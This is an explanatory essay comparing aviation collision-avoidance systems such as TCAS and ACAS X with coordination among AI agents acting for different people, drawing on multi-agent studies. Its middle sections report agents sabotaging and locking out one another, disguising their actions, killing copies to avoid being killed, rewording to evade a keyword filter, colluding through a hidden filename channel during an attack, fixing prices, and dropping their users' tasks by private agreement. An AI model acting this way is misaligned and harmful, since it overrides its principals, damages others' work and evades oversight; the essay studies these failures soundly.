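# Collision-avoidance protocols as models for coordinating independent AI agents

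## What do collision-avoidance protocols do, and why compare AI agents with vehicles?

A collision-avoidance protocol is a set of rules that keeps vehicles under separate command from hitting one another. Airliners, ships, cars, drones and warehouse robots all use one in some form. Each vehicle detects its neighbors or receives their signals, and applies the rules to its own movements, so nobody has to direct them all. In 2025 and 2026, as AI agents acting for different people started to operate in the same code, accounts and markets, researchers and policy writers began to ask whether similar rules could keep the agents from damaging each other's work.

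Two airliners flying head-on at the same height, each at 450 knots, cover the last 15 nautical miles between them in a minute. Both carry TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when a collision looks imminent, instructs the pilots to climb or descend, for example. If both crews climbed, they would still be on a collision course. The two TCAS units therefore exchange a short message so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, without either crew needing to know where the other is going or why.

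*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the software counterpart. A program sorts a list with a single call to a sorting function. One developer asks a coding agent to make the sorting ignore capital letters. Another developer, who doesn't know about the first, asks a different agent to let users sort in descending order. Both agents replace the same call. Each replacement does what its developer wanted, but the program cannot keep both. A programmer who saw both requests would have written one call that ignores case and optionally reverses the order.

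Here, an *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with little supervision. Its *principal* is the person or organization it acts for. The two coding agents are *independently deployed*, meaning that different principals started them and nobody arranged in advance how they would deal with each other. A *decentralized protocol* is a set of rules that each participant applies for itself, so that their joint behavior is safe without a central controller. *Deconfliction* means changing plans or actions to prevent a foreseen collision.

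For vehicles, a *collision* is physical contact, but for software agents the word has to be used more broadly, to mean two actions on a shared resource that together cause a harm neither causes alone. This definition covers the sorting call, as well as cases where the agents never edit the same line. In another example from Mediratta and colleagues, one agent writes a function that returns a list, while the agent writing the code that calls it expects a dictionary (a table whose entries are looked up by name). The two changes merge without a conflict, but the program then fails.

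A single planner could coordinate both agents, and for one team that is often sensible. Mediratta and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical in a large codebase, because the planner's workload grows with the number of principals. Thousands of people would have to route their requests through the planner and wait for it, and if it failed, they would all have to stop. Vehicles are an appealing model because they seem to coordinate without a central planner, although aviation, the best-documented case, mixes central and decentralized coordination.

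### Aviation's three layers

Aviation authorities divide the work of keeping aircraft apart into three layers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, describes these layers in *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), where ATM stands for air traffic management.

The first layer is the design of the airspace and the flight plans, which acts before any two aircraft are near each other. For instance, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones, so aircraft meeting head-on in level flight should be at different heights (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The second layer, separation provision, keeps aircraft at least a set distance apart. For airliners, this is mainly done by air traffic controllers, who follow the traffic on radar and give instructions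 by radio. The third layer is collision avoidance, which includes TCAS. TCAS acts mostly in the final minute before a potential impact.

Under ICAO's scheme, the last layer, collision avoidance, must activate "when the separation mode has been compromised", meaning that the second layer has failed, and it must not depend on the equipment that the second layer uses. Planners may not count collision avoidance when they calculate how safe their separation is, so they cannot justify spacing aircraft more closely by relying on TCAS. Similarly, FAA's *Air Carrier Operational Approval and Use of TCAS II* (2013), the American regulator's guidance to airlines, describes TCAS as a backup to the pilots' own eyes, right-of-way rules and air traffic control.

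TCAS is a very good backup. Two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, led to rules requiring large aircraft to carry a system independent of air traffic control, and TCAS came into broad use in the mid-1990s. In modeling work that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces collision risk about 8-fold when one of the two aircraft has it, and about 62-fold when both have it and both crews respond. But the first two layers have already removed most of the dangerous encounters before TCAS is needed. Worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to roughly one collision per 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues credit air traffic control, training and collision-avoidance technology together.

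Visual flying is the part of aviation that comes closest to running without a center. Near a small airport with no control tower, pilots look out of the window and stay "well clear" of each other, and each pilot judges what that means. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA paper (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), contrasts this arrangement, which spreads responsibility among the pilots in each encounter, with air traffic control, which gives it to one controller. Both depend on people. According to the paper, no operating mode in July 2025 yet authorized aircraft to keep themselves apart automatically, and it proposes how a regulator might come to allow this. Even TCAS, in its usual form, advises a pilot, who then flies the maneuver. Aviation regulators have so far declined to rely on the case that would matter most for AI agents, routine separation with no center and no human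 in the loop.

The same facts weaken the claim that central control cannot scale. Air traffic control scales by dividing airspace into sectors. Each controller is responsible for the aircraft in one sector and hands them over at its edge. A large codebase could be divided similarly, with a maintainer or an automatic queue deciding the order in which changes enter each part. But Wing and colleagues report that controllers in some areas are already at capacity, limited by workload and crowded radio frequencies. The bottleneck that worries Mediratta and colleagues is therefore real, though it arrives later than it would if one planner served ten thousand developers.

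Popular versions of the analogy tend to favor central control. *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Need a Traffic Controller*, a blog post by the software vendor Airia, compares two agents overwriting each other's changes to a customer record with a mid-air collision, and proposes a traffic controller as the remedy.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of agents can fail in different ways, and collision avoidance mainly addresses one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

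*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal, or nearly the same goal, fail to reach an outcome that would satisfy them all. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both keep people safe, provided everyone picks the same side.

*Conflict* is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes wars and lawsuits. It can also include minor problems, such as restaurant tables sitting empty because everyone's AI assistant reserved a table at every restaurant in town so that its user could decide later.

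*Collusion* is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it, as when sellers who ought to compete agree on a price.

Engineers built collision avoidance to prevent miscoordination, in which agents fail to coordinate even though their interests nearly align. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two autonomous vehicles on one road. The cars have different owners and destinations, but a crash would harm each owner far more than a risky overtaking maneuver could help. Yielding also sacrifices little, because an airliner that descends for a minute still reaches its destination.

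The agents in the sorting example are close to this. Their principals want different things, so the broken program counts as conflict under the definitions. But both principals would accept the combined call, and the agents' only difficulty is finding it. The resemblance to traffic disappears when the instructions are incompatible, as in an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. A right-of-way rule could settle which agent goes ahead and might prevent a fight, but it could not give the other two principals what they asked for. An agent that yields there has failed its task, which gives it a reason to break the rule. The airliner had no such reason, because yielding delayed it by only a minute.

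A protocol for cooperation may also give agents a means to collude. Rival airlines should coordinate their altitudes but not their fares. TCAS gives them no way to discuss fares, since its coordination messages carry little more than a direction to avoid. AI agents would probably coordinate in ordinary language, so they could use the same channel to agree on who edits which file and what prices to charge. In tests by Anthropic, agents with a private channel began fixing prices almost immediately.

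Developers may find it hard to reduce all three failures at once. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 review, that training agents to defer to one another makes collusion easier, while training them to compete or to resist exploitation invites conflict. In one of the incidents, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated without difficulty, using filenames as a hidden message board while they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

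### Ships and self-driving cars

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) explicitly compare AI agents with ships in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*. They begin with a car carrier on its maiden voyage from China to Europe, which crosses jurisdictions, passes between competing nations and adjusts its course to the tracked routes of other vessels. They then put an AI agent in the ship's place. They argue that expecting agents to interact safely by default is like expecting thousands of unregulated ships to organize safe shipping lanes for themselves.

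Most of what they propose concerns identification and law. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and they argue that AI systems should similarly have unique IDs, public registries and a central place for incident reports. The law of the sea obliges states to cooperate, and they suggest that the Council of Europe's AI treaty could be a starting point for something similar. They don't specify how one agent should give way to another, but they point to emerging standards for messages between agents. This paper, the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues and the review by Anderson are not independent sources, because both authors of this paper work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the other two.

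Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz acknowledge that the sea is simpler than a world of interacting agents. The difference matters a good deal for tracking. Captains who know another ship's position, speed and heading have most of what they need to keep clear of it. An agent's registration number helps an investigator find the responsible party afterwards, but it can't be used to predict which line of code the agent is about to rewrite.

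Comparisons between AI agents and self-driving cars have mostly concerned levels of autonomy, meaning how much of the task the machine performs without a person. In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) extend the comparison to how people and machines interact. They propose six kinds of relation, based on studies of roads shared by human drivers and automated cars and on research into how people use computers: passive, deterministic, assistive, cooperative, competitive and confrontational. Several can hold at once, as when a self-driving car assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for the fare.

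The scheme is preliminary and concerns relations between machines and people, so it offers no rule for two agents that meet. But Lorente and colleagues also say that designers have made today's autonomous vehicles defensive because the cars cannot fully interpret the human settings they drive through. In an unclear situation, a car can slow down or stop. An AI agent may not always have an equally safe option, since abandoning a half-finished change to a database may do more damage than completing it.

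### Four assumptions to test

The case for borrowing from vehicles rests on four features of traffic, each of which is only an assumption for AI agents. First, a few numbers are enough to describe the situation. Katz and colleagues list the five quantities that ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses to choose vertical maneuvers: the difference in height $h$, the two aircraft's vertical speeds $\dot{h}_0$ and $\dot{h}_1$, the previous instruction $a_{\text{prev}}$, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Second, known physics limits what a vehicle can do in the next few seconds, so its neighbors can predict its movement. Third, nobody involved wants a crash. Fourth, participants have known identities, and TCAS depends on this because the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its maneuver first.

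## What happens when AI agents with separate instructions meet and no protocol exists?

In each episode of the migration experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible tasks and no rule for resolving the conflict. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a fourth machine ran a Python backend (the part of a program that users don't see). One agent had to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

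With every model the researchers tested, the agents started a turf war. They stopped each other's programs, shut each other out of accounts and disguised what they were doing, and they grew more aggressive as the episode went on. They could do this because the researchers had given them administrator rights.

According to Anthropic, all the models quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and this misreading started the fighting. The Rust agent installs its backend, and a few minutes later something has replaced it. Its instructions don't mention other agents with different assignments, so sabotage looks like a reasonable explanation. Once it defends its version with a script that removes competitors, it really is sabotaging the other two agents, and the mistaken belief becomes partly true. The agents could have corrected the misreading by briefly announcing what their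 users had asked for, though this would not have settled which language to use.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- Force: one agent ended the dispute by revoking the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a resolution, for example by standing down.
- No settlement within the four hours.

Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, ended 98% of its runs in a truce. Most runs of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models also settled faster, mostly within two hours.

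The 98% truce rate slightly overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some of those runs, one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace, and Anthropic counted the run as a truce. On a company's real server, the lockout might have done damage before the agent undid it. Agents also sometimes fought even after considering who might be on the other side. In one run of Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, an agent noted that revoking access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against the prospect of an endless deployment war.

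*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers set up the fight by combining contradictory tasks with administrator rights, which rarely occur together in normal use. The percentages therefore describe how such conflicts end, and can't be used to estimate how often they start. Conflicts do occur in real deployment, where Anthropic saw the behavior on which it based the study's design. It has described one accidental case in which copies of Mythos 5, working on mathematics problems, sometimes started up in the same directory with shared files and usage limits. Their tasks did not conflict, yet many of the agents killed the others and tried to avoid being killed. Some wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was shutting them down and changed their vocabulary to get past it.

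### Did the truces serve the users?

Many of the truces look like what a considerate employee would do. The agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They apologized in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and then admitted that it had not.

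In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled among themselves which language to use by holding a tournament. They compared the program's performance in each language and agreed to keep the winner. The Rust agent had proposed an objective test while privately reasoning that Rust would probably win, and in a note it warned itself against being seen as choosing a metric that favored Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gracefully handed over the codebase and gave up on what their users had asked for.

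The three users' tasks excluded each other, so two users were always going to be disappointed. The agents were wrong to choose which two. A user might want Go because the whole team knows it, which a speed test doesn't measure. *The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that agreement among the agents should never decide whether a user's task is finished, and that this requires rules the agents cannot rewrite.

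That seems right for the migration, where asking a person would have been little trouble, but always asking could be burdensome. The two developers in the sorting example from Mediratta and colleagues would both have accepted a combined call, and they would probably rather not hear about it. Agents can reasonably work out how to satisfy two compatible requests, but their principals should decide whether to drop one. A truce rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so even a rate of 98% doesn't show how many users got an outcome they would have accepted.

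### Eighty agents build a game

Agents can also interfere with each other when they have the same goal. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Agents proposed changes to the game through pull requests, which take effect once someone merges them into the main version.

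In the swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged very few. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. For both models, the share of pull requests they merged fell steeply as the swarm grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of what they opened, largely because their agents hardly worked together. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. Suppose an agent wrote a fraction $w_f$ of file $f$, so that other agents wrote $1-w_f$. The agent's score is the average of $1-w_f$ over its files, weighted by $w_f$:

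$$S=\frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent that touches only its own files scores 0 for sharing, and one that writes all of one file and 5% of another scores about 0.05. The blog post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* points out that tiny edits to other agents' files therefore do not make an agent look collaborative. The median agent scored low for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Only Sonnet 5 combined fairly high sharing with a high merge rate.

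Keeping to separate files can be a reasonable way for agents to avoid conflicts, much as aviation assigns eastbound and westbound traffic to different altitudes. But the parts of a game depend on each other much more than two flights do, and separate files cannot prevent a mismatch such as one agent's code returning a list where another's expects a dictionary. None of the swarms produced a good game, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste. The merge rates therefore show how well the agents avoided conflicting edits, but they are little evidence of the quality of their joint work.

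Anthropic also tried assigning roles, or naming one agent CEO and telling the rest to take assignments from it, but neither made much difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the CEO title was empty because the agent had no power to cancel work or control a budget.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

Most everyday conflicts probably fall between the migration, where only one user could win, and the game, where all the agents had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies conflicts of this kind, using simulated users who want different things from one limited resource but have room for a useful compromise.

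The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. They compared three arrangements, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each. In the first, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In the second, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. In the third, each user also had a separate agent, but the agents had no message channel.

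In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (units of text a language model produces), but the budget is 100 million. Each researcher tells an agent about deadlines and what happens if a job is late, and the agents have to infer which jobs matter most. The score is the value of the finished jobs divided by the highest value possible under any plan.

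In the second setting, four developers each want a repair merged before a software release, but only one or two machines can test the code, and not every repair can make the release. The score is again a share of the best possible value. The third setting is a fully booked clinic with 17 to 52 callers, where fitting in an urgent patient means moving someone else's routine appointment. A run succeeds for a patient if the clinic books that patient in time and finds a new slot for the person it moved.

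| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent per user | Opus 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Testing machines | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

All the separate agents in the table could send messages. In the fourth setting, a group order or booking, one user makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

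Paliskara and colleagues found different causes in different settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing at all. As the group grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on the OpenAI and Alibaba models had the opposite fault. They killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did. Awkwardly for anyone designing a rule against this, runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. (A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones.)

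The group orders failed for a more mundane reason, with agents checking out before they had read their messages. When an agent placed an order, another agent had already sent it the special request in 94–99% of runs, but the request had reached the text the ordering agent was working from in only 47–67% of runs.

Letting agents message each other did not always improve results. With the computing budget, agents without a message channel fell to 7% of the best possible value for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without messages, scoring 81.0% compared with 69.5% with messages on the runs completed under both arrangements. The clinic's agents could still coordinate through shared patient notes, which they could all read and write.

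The remedies varied as much as the causes:

- For the computing budget, adding a team leader helped at every group size, even a leader who could only give advice. This counts against the idea that the game-building CEO failed purely for lack of power. The leaders here had a clearer job, which was to get the most valuable work done.
- In the clinic, three standing instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator working without them. One told agents not to fob off an urgent patient with an alternative to a same-day visit.
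- For group orders, written house rules against overriding other users helped somewhat, but the overriding continued. A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages did more. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73.1% succeeded with the check and 45.5% without it.

The comparison gives the coordinator one advantage, since it starts with every user's request. This arrangement is practical for a research group sharing a budget, but competing companies are unlikely to give their plans to a common agent. The disadvantage of separate agents also appears outside these four settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code performed worse than one alone.

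### Will better models settle this unaided?

Perhaps a model that is good enough at working out what others know and want needs no protocol, since it will recognize a conflict and negotiate. The evidence for this optimistic view comes mainly from Mythos 5, whose agents almost always made peace where Opus 4.6 agents usually had not. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The evidence that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. Anthropic traces the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to their failure to consider the other agents' goals, which also lends this view some support.

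Anthropic nonetheless concludes that coordination follows neither from greater intelligence nor from the alignment of each agent (how well it behaves as its developer intends). It observes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater skill sometimes just meant using force sooner. Sonnet 5, from a less powerful line of models, ranked second in truces, behind Mythos 5 and ahead of Mythos Preview, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*.

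The clinic results also suggest that individual ability does not carry over to groups. When each patient's details arrived in pieces over several calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator of the five models, at 92.6%. With one agent per patient, it fell to 56.9% and third place, behind Opus 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

There is less evidence about alignment, but it fits the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, a report on the model's pre-release testing, rates its behavior slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, yet Mythos 5 was better at making peace. Anderson's general point that a group need not have the safety properties of its members gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Each migration agent, for instance, was trying to do what its user had asked.

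I find it hard to read the truces as a pure effect of capability in any case.

A LessWrong user writing about the study guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the improvement shows that developers can train models to coordinate, which is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion. But the three agents in each migration were copies of one model. Agents from different companies may have learned different ways of resolving conflicts, and the experiment did not test them together.

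A result from the testing-machine setting suggests that a shared order of priority can be enough for separate agents to coordinate well. Without one, the agents mostly ignored the relative importance of the repairs. For any two repairs they merged, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority. With a team leader who also announced which repair to drop, the teams reached 97% of the best possible value, above the coordinator, although this rests on only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order alone, even though the model was no more capable than before. The release manager set the order in this case, but agents working for strangers would need some way to agree on one themselves.

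## How do two aircraft avoid choosing the same maneuver?

If two airliners' TCAS units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher Mode S address switches. The address is a unique 24-bit number assigned to each modern transponder, the unit on an aircraft that answers radar signals. It has nothing to do with how important the flight is, and neither crew takes part in the decision. Before this can happen, each aircraft has to detect the other and work out whether it needs to move.

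### From radio reply to instruction

A Mode S transponder broadcasts its address once a second. When a TCAS unit picks up the broadcast, it sends a query to that address, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS gets the distance from the time the reply takes, and a rough bearing from its antenna. It queries distant aircraft every five seconds and close ones every second. None of this requires ground equipment, but the FAA warns in its booklet on TCAS II that the system gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

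From successive replies, TCAS calculates how quickly the gap is closing. It measures danger in seconds, not miles. For distance $r$ and height difference $h$, the two times are

$$\tau_{\text{range}}=\frac{r}{\text{closing speed}},\qquad \tau_{\text{vertical}}=\frac{h}{\text{vertical closing speed}}.$$

TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are closest to each other and the time until they reach the same height. For an aircraft flying between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it issues a traffic alert when both times fall below 40 seconds. The crew then look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. When both times fall below 25 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Above 20,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 and 35 seconds.

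Calculated times alone would miss some dangerous cases. An aircraft slowly overtaking another can get very close while the calculated time stays long, and two aircraft in level flight at the same height have no vertical closing speed. TCAS therefore also uses fixed limits for distance and height difference. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, a distance under 0.55 nautical miles meets the first test for a resolution advisory whatever the closing speed, and a height difference under 600 feet meets the second.

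To choose the advisory, TCAS projects what would happen if its own aircraft climbed and what would happen if it descended. In both projections, the crew take five seconds to react, and the aircraft then reaches a steady vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS picks the direction that leaves more vertical space at closest approach, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction leaves enough space, which is 350 feet at these heights and more at higher ones.

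TCAS then selects the weakest maneuver in that direction that provides enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet and TCAS has already selected a downward maneuver. Limiting the climb to 500 feet per minute or stopping it altogether would leave too little space. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises that rather than descending at 2,500. A smaller maneuver disturbs the flight path less and keeps the aircraft closer to the altitude its controller assigned. TCAS keeps checking until the aircraft have passed each other, and it can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

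### Who goes up?

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 8,000 feet, both in level flight, and both crews receive an advisory 25 seconds before closest approach. After the five-second delay, each aircraft changes height at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, for 20 seconds. Write $s=+1$ for an aircraft that climbs, $s=-1$ for one that descends and $s=0$ for one that stays level. The vertical separation at closest approach is

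$$25\times 20\times|s_A-s_B| = 500\,|s_A-s_B|\ \text{feet}.$$

If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they would pass 1,000 feet apart if each reached 1,500 feet per minute instantly. A real aircraft takes about three seconds to reach that rate and moves about 40 feet less as a result, so the separation is nearer 920 feet. If only one aircraft moves, they pass 500 feet apart, which is still enough. If both climb, they gain no separation and are worse off than if one of them had no TCAS.

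Two aircraft running the same software can still choose the same maneuver. In a perfectly symmetrical encounter, both units have the same information, so a program without any random element will make the same choice on both. *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters* (Smyrnakis, Aitken and Veres, 2016) describes a version of this problem with two small drones that faced each other and could fly at a high or a low altitude. The drones exchanged no messages. Every eight seconds, each one used the other's past moves to estimate which altitude it would choose next, and picked the other altitude. Both began low, moved up after two rounds, and then moved back down. They separated only when one drone happened to adjust its estimate more slowly than the other. A hovering drone can tolerate a few failed rounds, but an airliner with 25 seconds' warning would have time for only about three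 decisions at this pace, and it needs most of that time for the maneuver itself.

TCAS avoids this with a message and a tie-break. The FAA describes the rule as follows:

1. Before choosing a direction, a TCAS unit checks whether the other aircraft has already sent a message about its own choice.
2. If a message has arrived, the unit chooses the opposite direction.
3. If not, the unit chooses from the geometry of the encounter and starts transmitting its choice once a second.
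4. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses.

In most TCAS encounters, one aircraft detects the threat a moment earlier and chooses its maneuver first, whatever its address. If both choose at the same time, the aircraft with the lower address takes priority. Whichever chose first, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its advisory once if the geometry changes, and the other must then reverse too. Katz and colleagues' summary, in which the aircraft with the lower address leads and the other follows, is slightly too simple.

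The message is a prohibition. An aircraft that is about to climb sends "do not climb," and one that is about to descend sends "do not descend." An aircraft that receives "do not climb" can then choose any advisory in the downward group, from leveling off to a steep descent. Apart from this, the units can only cancel an earlier message and send a few bits that guard against errors.

### Why not compute the best joint maneuver?

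Katz and colleagues accept that, in theory, the aircraft could do better than the leader-follower rule by sharing all their sensor data and calculating the best pair of maneuvers together. But a joint calculation needs more computing and more radio messages, on frequencies that TCAS already shares with air traffic control radar. It also works poorly when the aircraft's estimates of each other's positions are very uncertain.

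Computation is the hardest part of coordination. In *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar (2013) compared ways of coordinating ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. When each aircraft acts on its own incomplete observations, Asmar notes, the number of possible joint plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead, and even a plan provably close to the best is infeasible to compute. Earlier researchers had made the problem manageable by treating both aircraft as one system with one planner, but Asmar reports that the simple leader-follower rule outperformed this approach.

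He then simulated about 1.3 million encounters between equipped aircraft and measured the *risk ratio*, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment and rule | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| One aircraft with ACAS X, the other with only a Mode S transponder | 0.015 |
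| Both with ACAS X, no coordination | 0.053 |
| Both with ACAS X, basic leader-follower rule | 0.0066 |
| Both with ACAS X, full leader-follower rule | 0.0019 |
| Both with TCAS | 0.0025 |

Without coordination, two aircraft with ACAS X did worse than one aircraft with ACAS X and one without. The comparison is rough, because the runs with one equipped aircraft used a separate and more varied set of encounters. More than half of the near collisions in the uncoordinated runs would not have happened if neither aircraft had carried the system. As in the worked example, two competent systems interfered with each other, but here it happened across many encounters.

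Under the basic rule, the leader ignores the follower. The full rule makes the leader account for a follower that has already started to maneuver, and it discourages either aircraft from switching direction before the other has had time to respond. These additions cut the remaining risk by more than two thirds.

Asmar also tested coordination without radio messages about direction. The follower predicted the leader's maneuver by modeling the encounter from the leader's side, then did the opposite. With perfect information, the risk ratio was 0.0086. With realistic sensor errors, it rose to 0.035, compared with 0.0025 for the full message rule using the same set of maneuvers. The errors gave the two units different estimates of where the aircraft were, so the follower sometimes predicted the wrong maneuver.

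Short messages also let old and new systems work together. Since the message contains a direction and no reasons, TCAS can coordinate with an aircraft whose software works completely differently. In Asmar's simulations, pairs of aircraft with one using TCAS and the other ACAS X had risk ratios of 0.0021 and 0.0026, depending on which one led. ICAO accepted ACAS X as a fully interoperable alternative to TCAS. European Union (2025) rules let operators of larger turbine-powered aircraft carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large commercial aircraft. A joint optimizer would have required airlines to replace all their collision-avoidance systems at once, or to keep a second method for encounters with aircraft using older systems.

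### How ACAS X chooses

TCAS consists of many if-then rules, and changing one can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. To fill in the table, the designers describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a cost for each step.

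The situation consists of the five quantities listed earlier, such as the height difference and the previous advisory. In the version Asmar describes, a grid divides these into about 15 million states. The other aircraft's vertical speed changes at random. After a first advisory, the crew have a one-in-six chance each second of starting to respond, so the average delay is five seconds.

This version assigns a penalty of 0.65 to a near collision, 0.008 to reversing an advisory, and at most 0.0023 to issuing one in ordinary cases. Ignoring reversals, an advisory is worth issuing once it lowers the chance of a near collision by about 0.35 percentage points ($0.0023/0.65$). The penalties therefore determine how cautious the system is, and the designers adjusted them over several rounds of testing.

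A computer then solves the problem backward in time, by *dynamic programming*. At the moment when the aircraft pass, it is clear which states are near collisions. One second earlier, the computer can work out the expected cost of each action from the states it might lead to, and it repeats this for two seconds earlier, three seconds, and so on:

$$Q_{k}(s,a)=C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s',a').$$

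Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with $k$ seconds left, $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The equation takes a minimum because the system will again choose the action with the lowest expected total cost at the next step.

If two aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same height and there is still time, the best action is often to wait, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher. Katz and colleagues also show a region just before impact where the table gives no recommendation, because neither climbing nor descending would help.

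In flight, ACAS X does not know the exact state, because its sensors are imperfect. It assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each state that fits its measurements, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the other aircraft is slightly above with probability 0.7 and slightly below with probability 0.3. The penalty is 0.20 for moving toward it and 0.02 for moving away. The expected penalty is $0.7\times0.20+0.3\times0.02=0.146$ for climbing and 0.074 for descending, so ACAS X advises a descent. This method ignores the value of gathering more information, which does little harm here because climbing or descending barely helps the crew locate the other aircraft. It would suit AI agents less well, since they can often remove the uncertainty by asking a question.

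The aircraft coordinate at this last step. If the leader in the example sends "do not descend," the follower's software adds an infinite penalty to every downward action, which leaves climbing as the action with the lowest penalty. The designers could add this coordination rule without recomputing the table.

The table also assumes that the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system and will not cooperate. Asmar tested a table that assumed cooperation instead. This table lowered the risk ratio between equipped aircraft by 6.5%, but raised it by 8% against one type of unequipped aircraft and 25% against another. Overall, it was safer to assume the other aircraft would not cooperate and add coordination afterwards.

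### Turns and third aircraft

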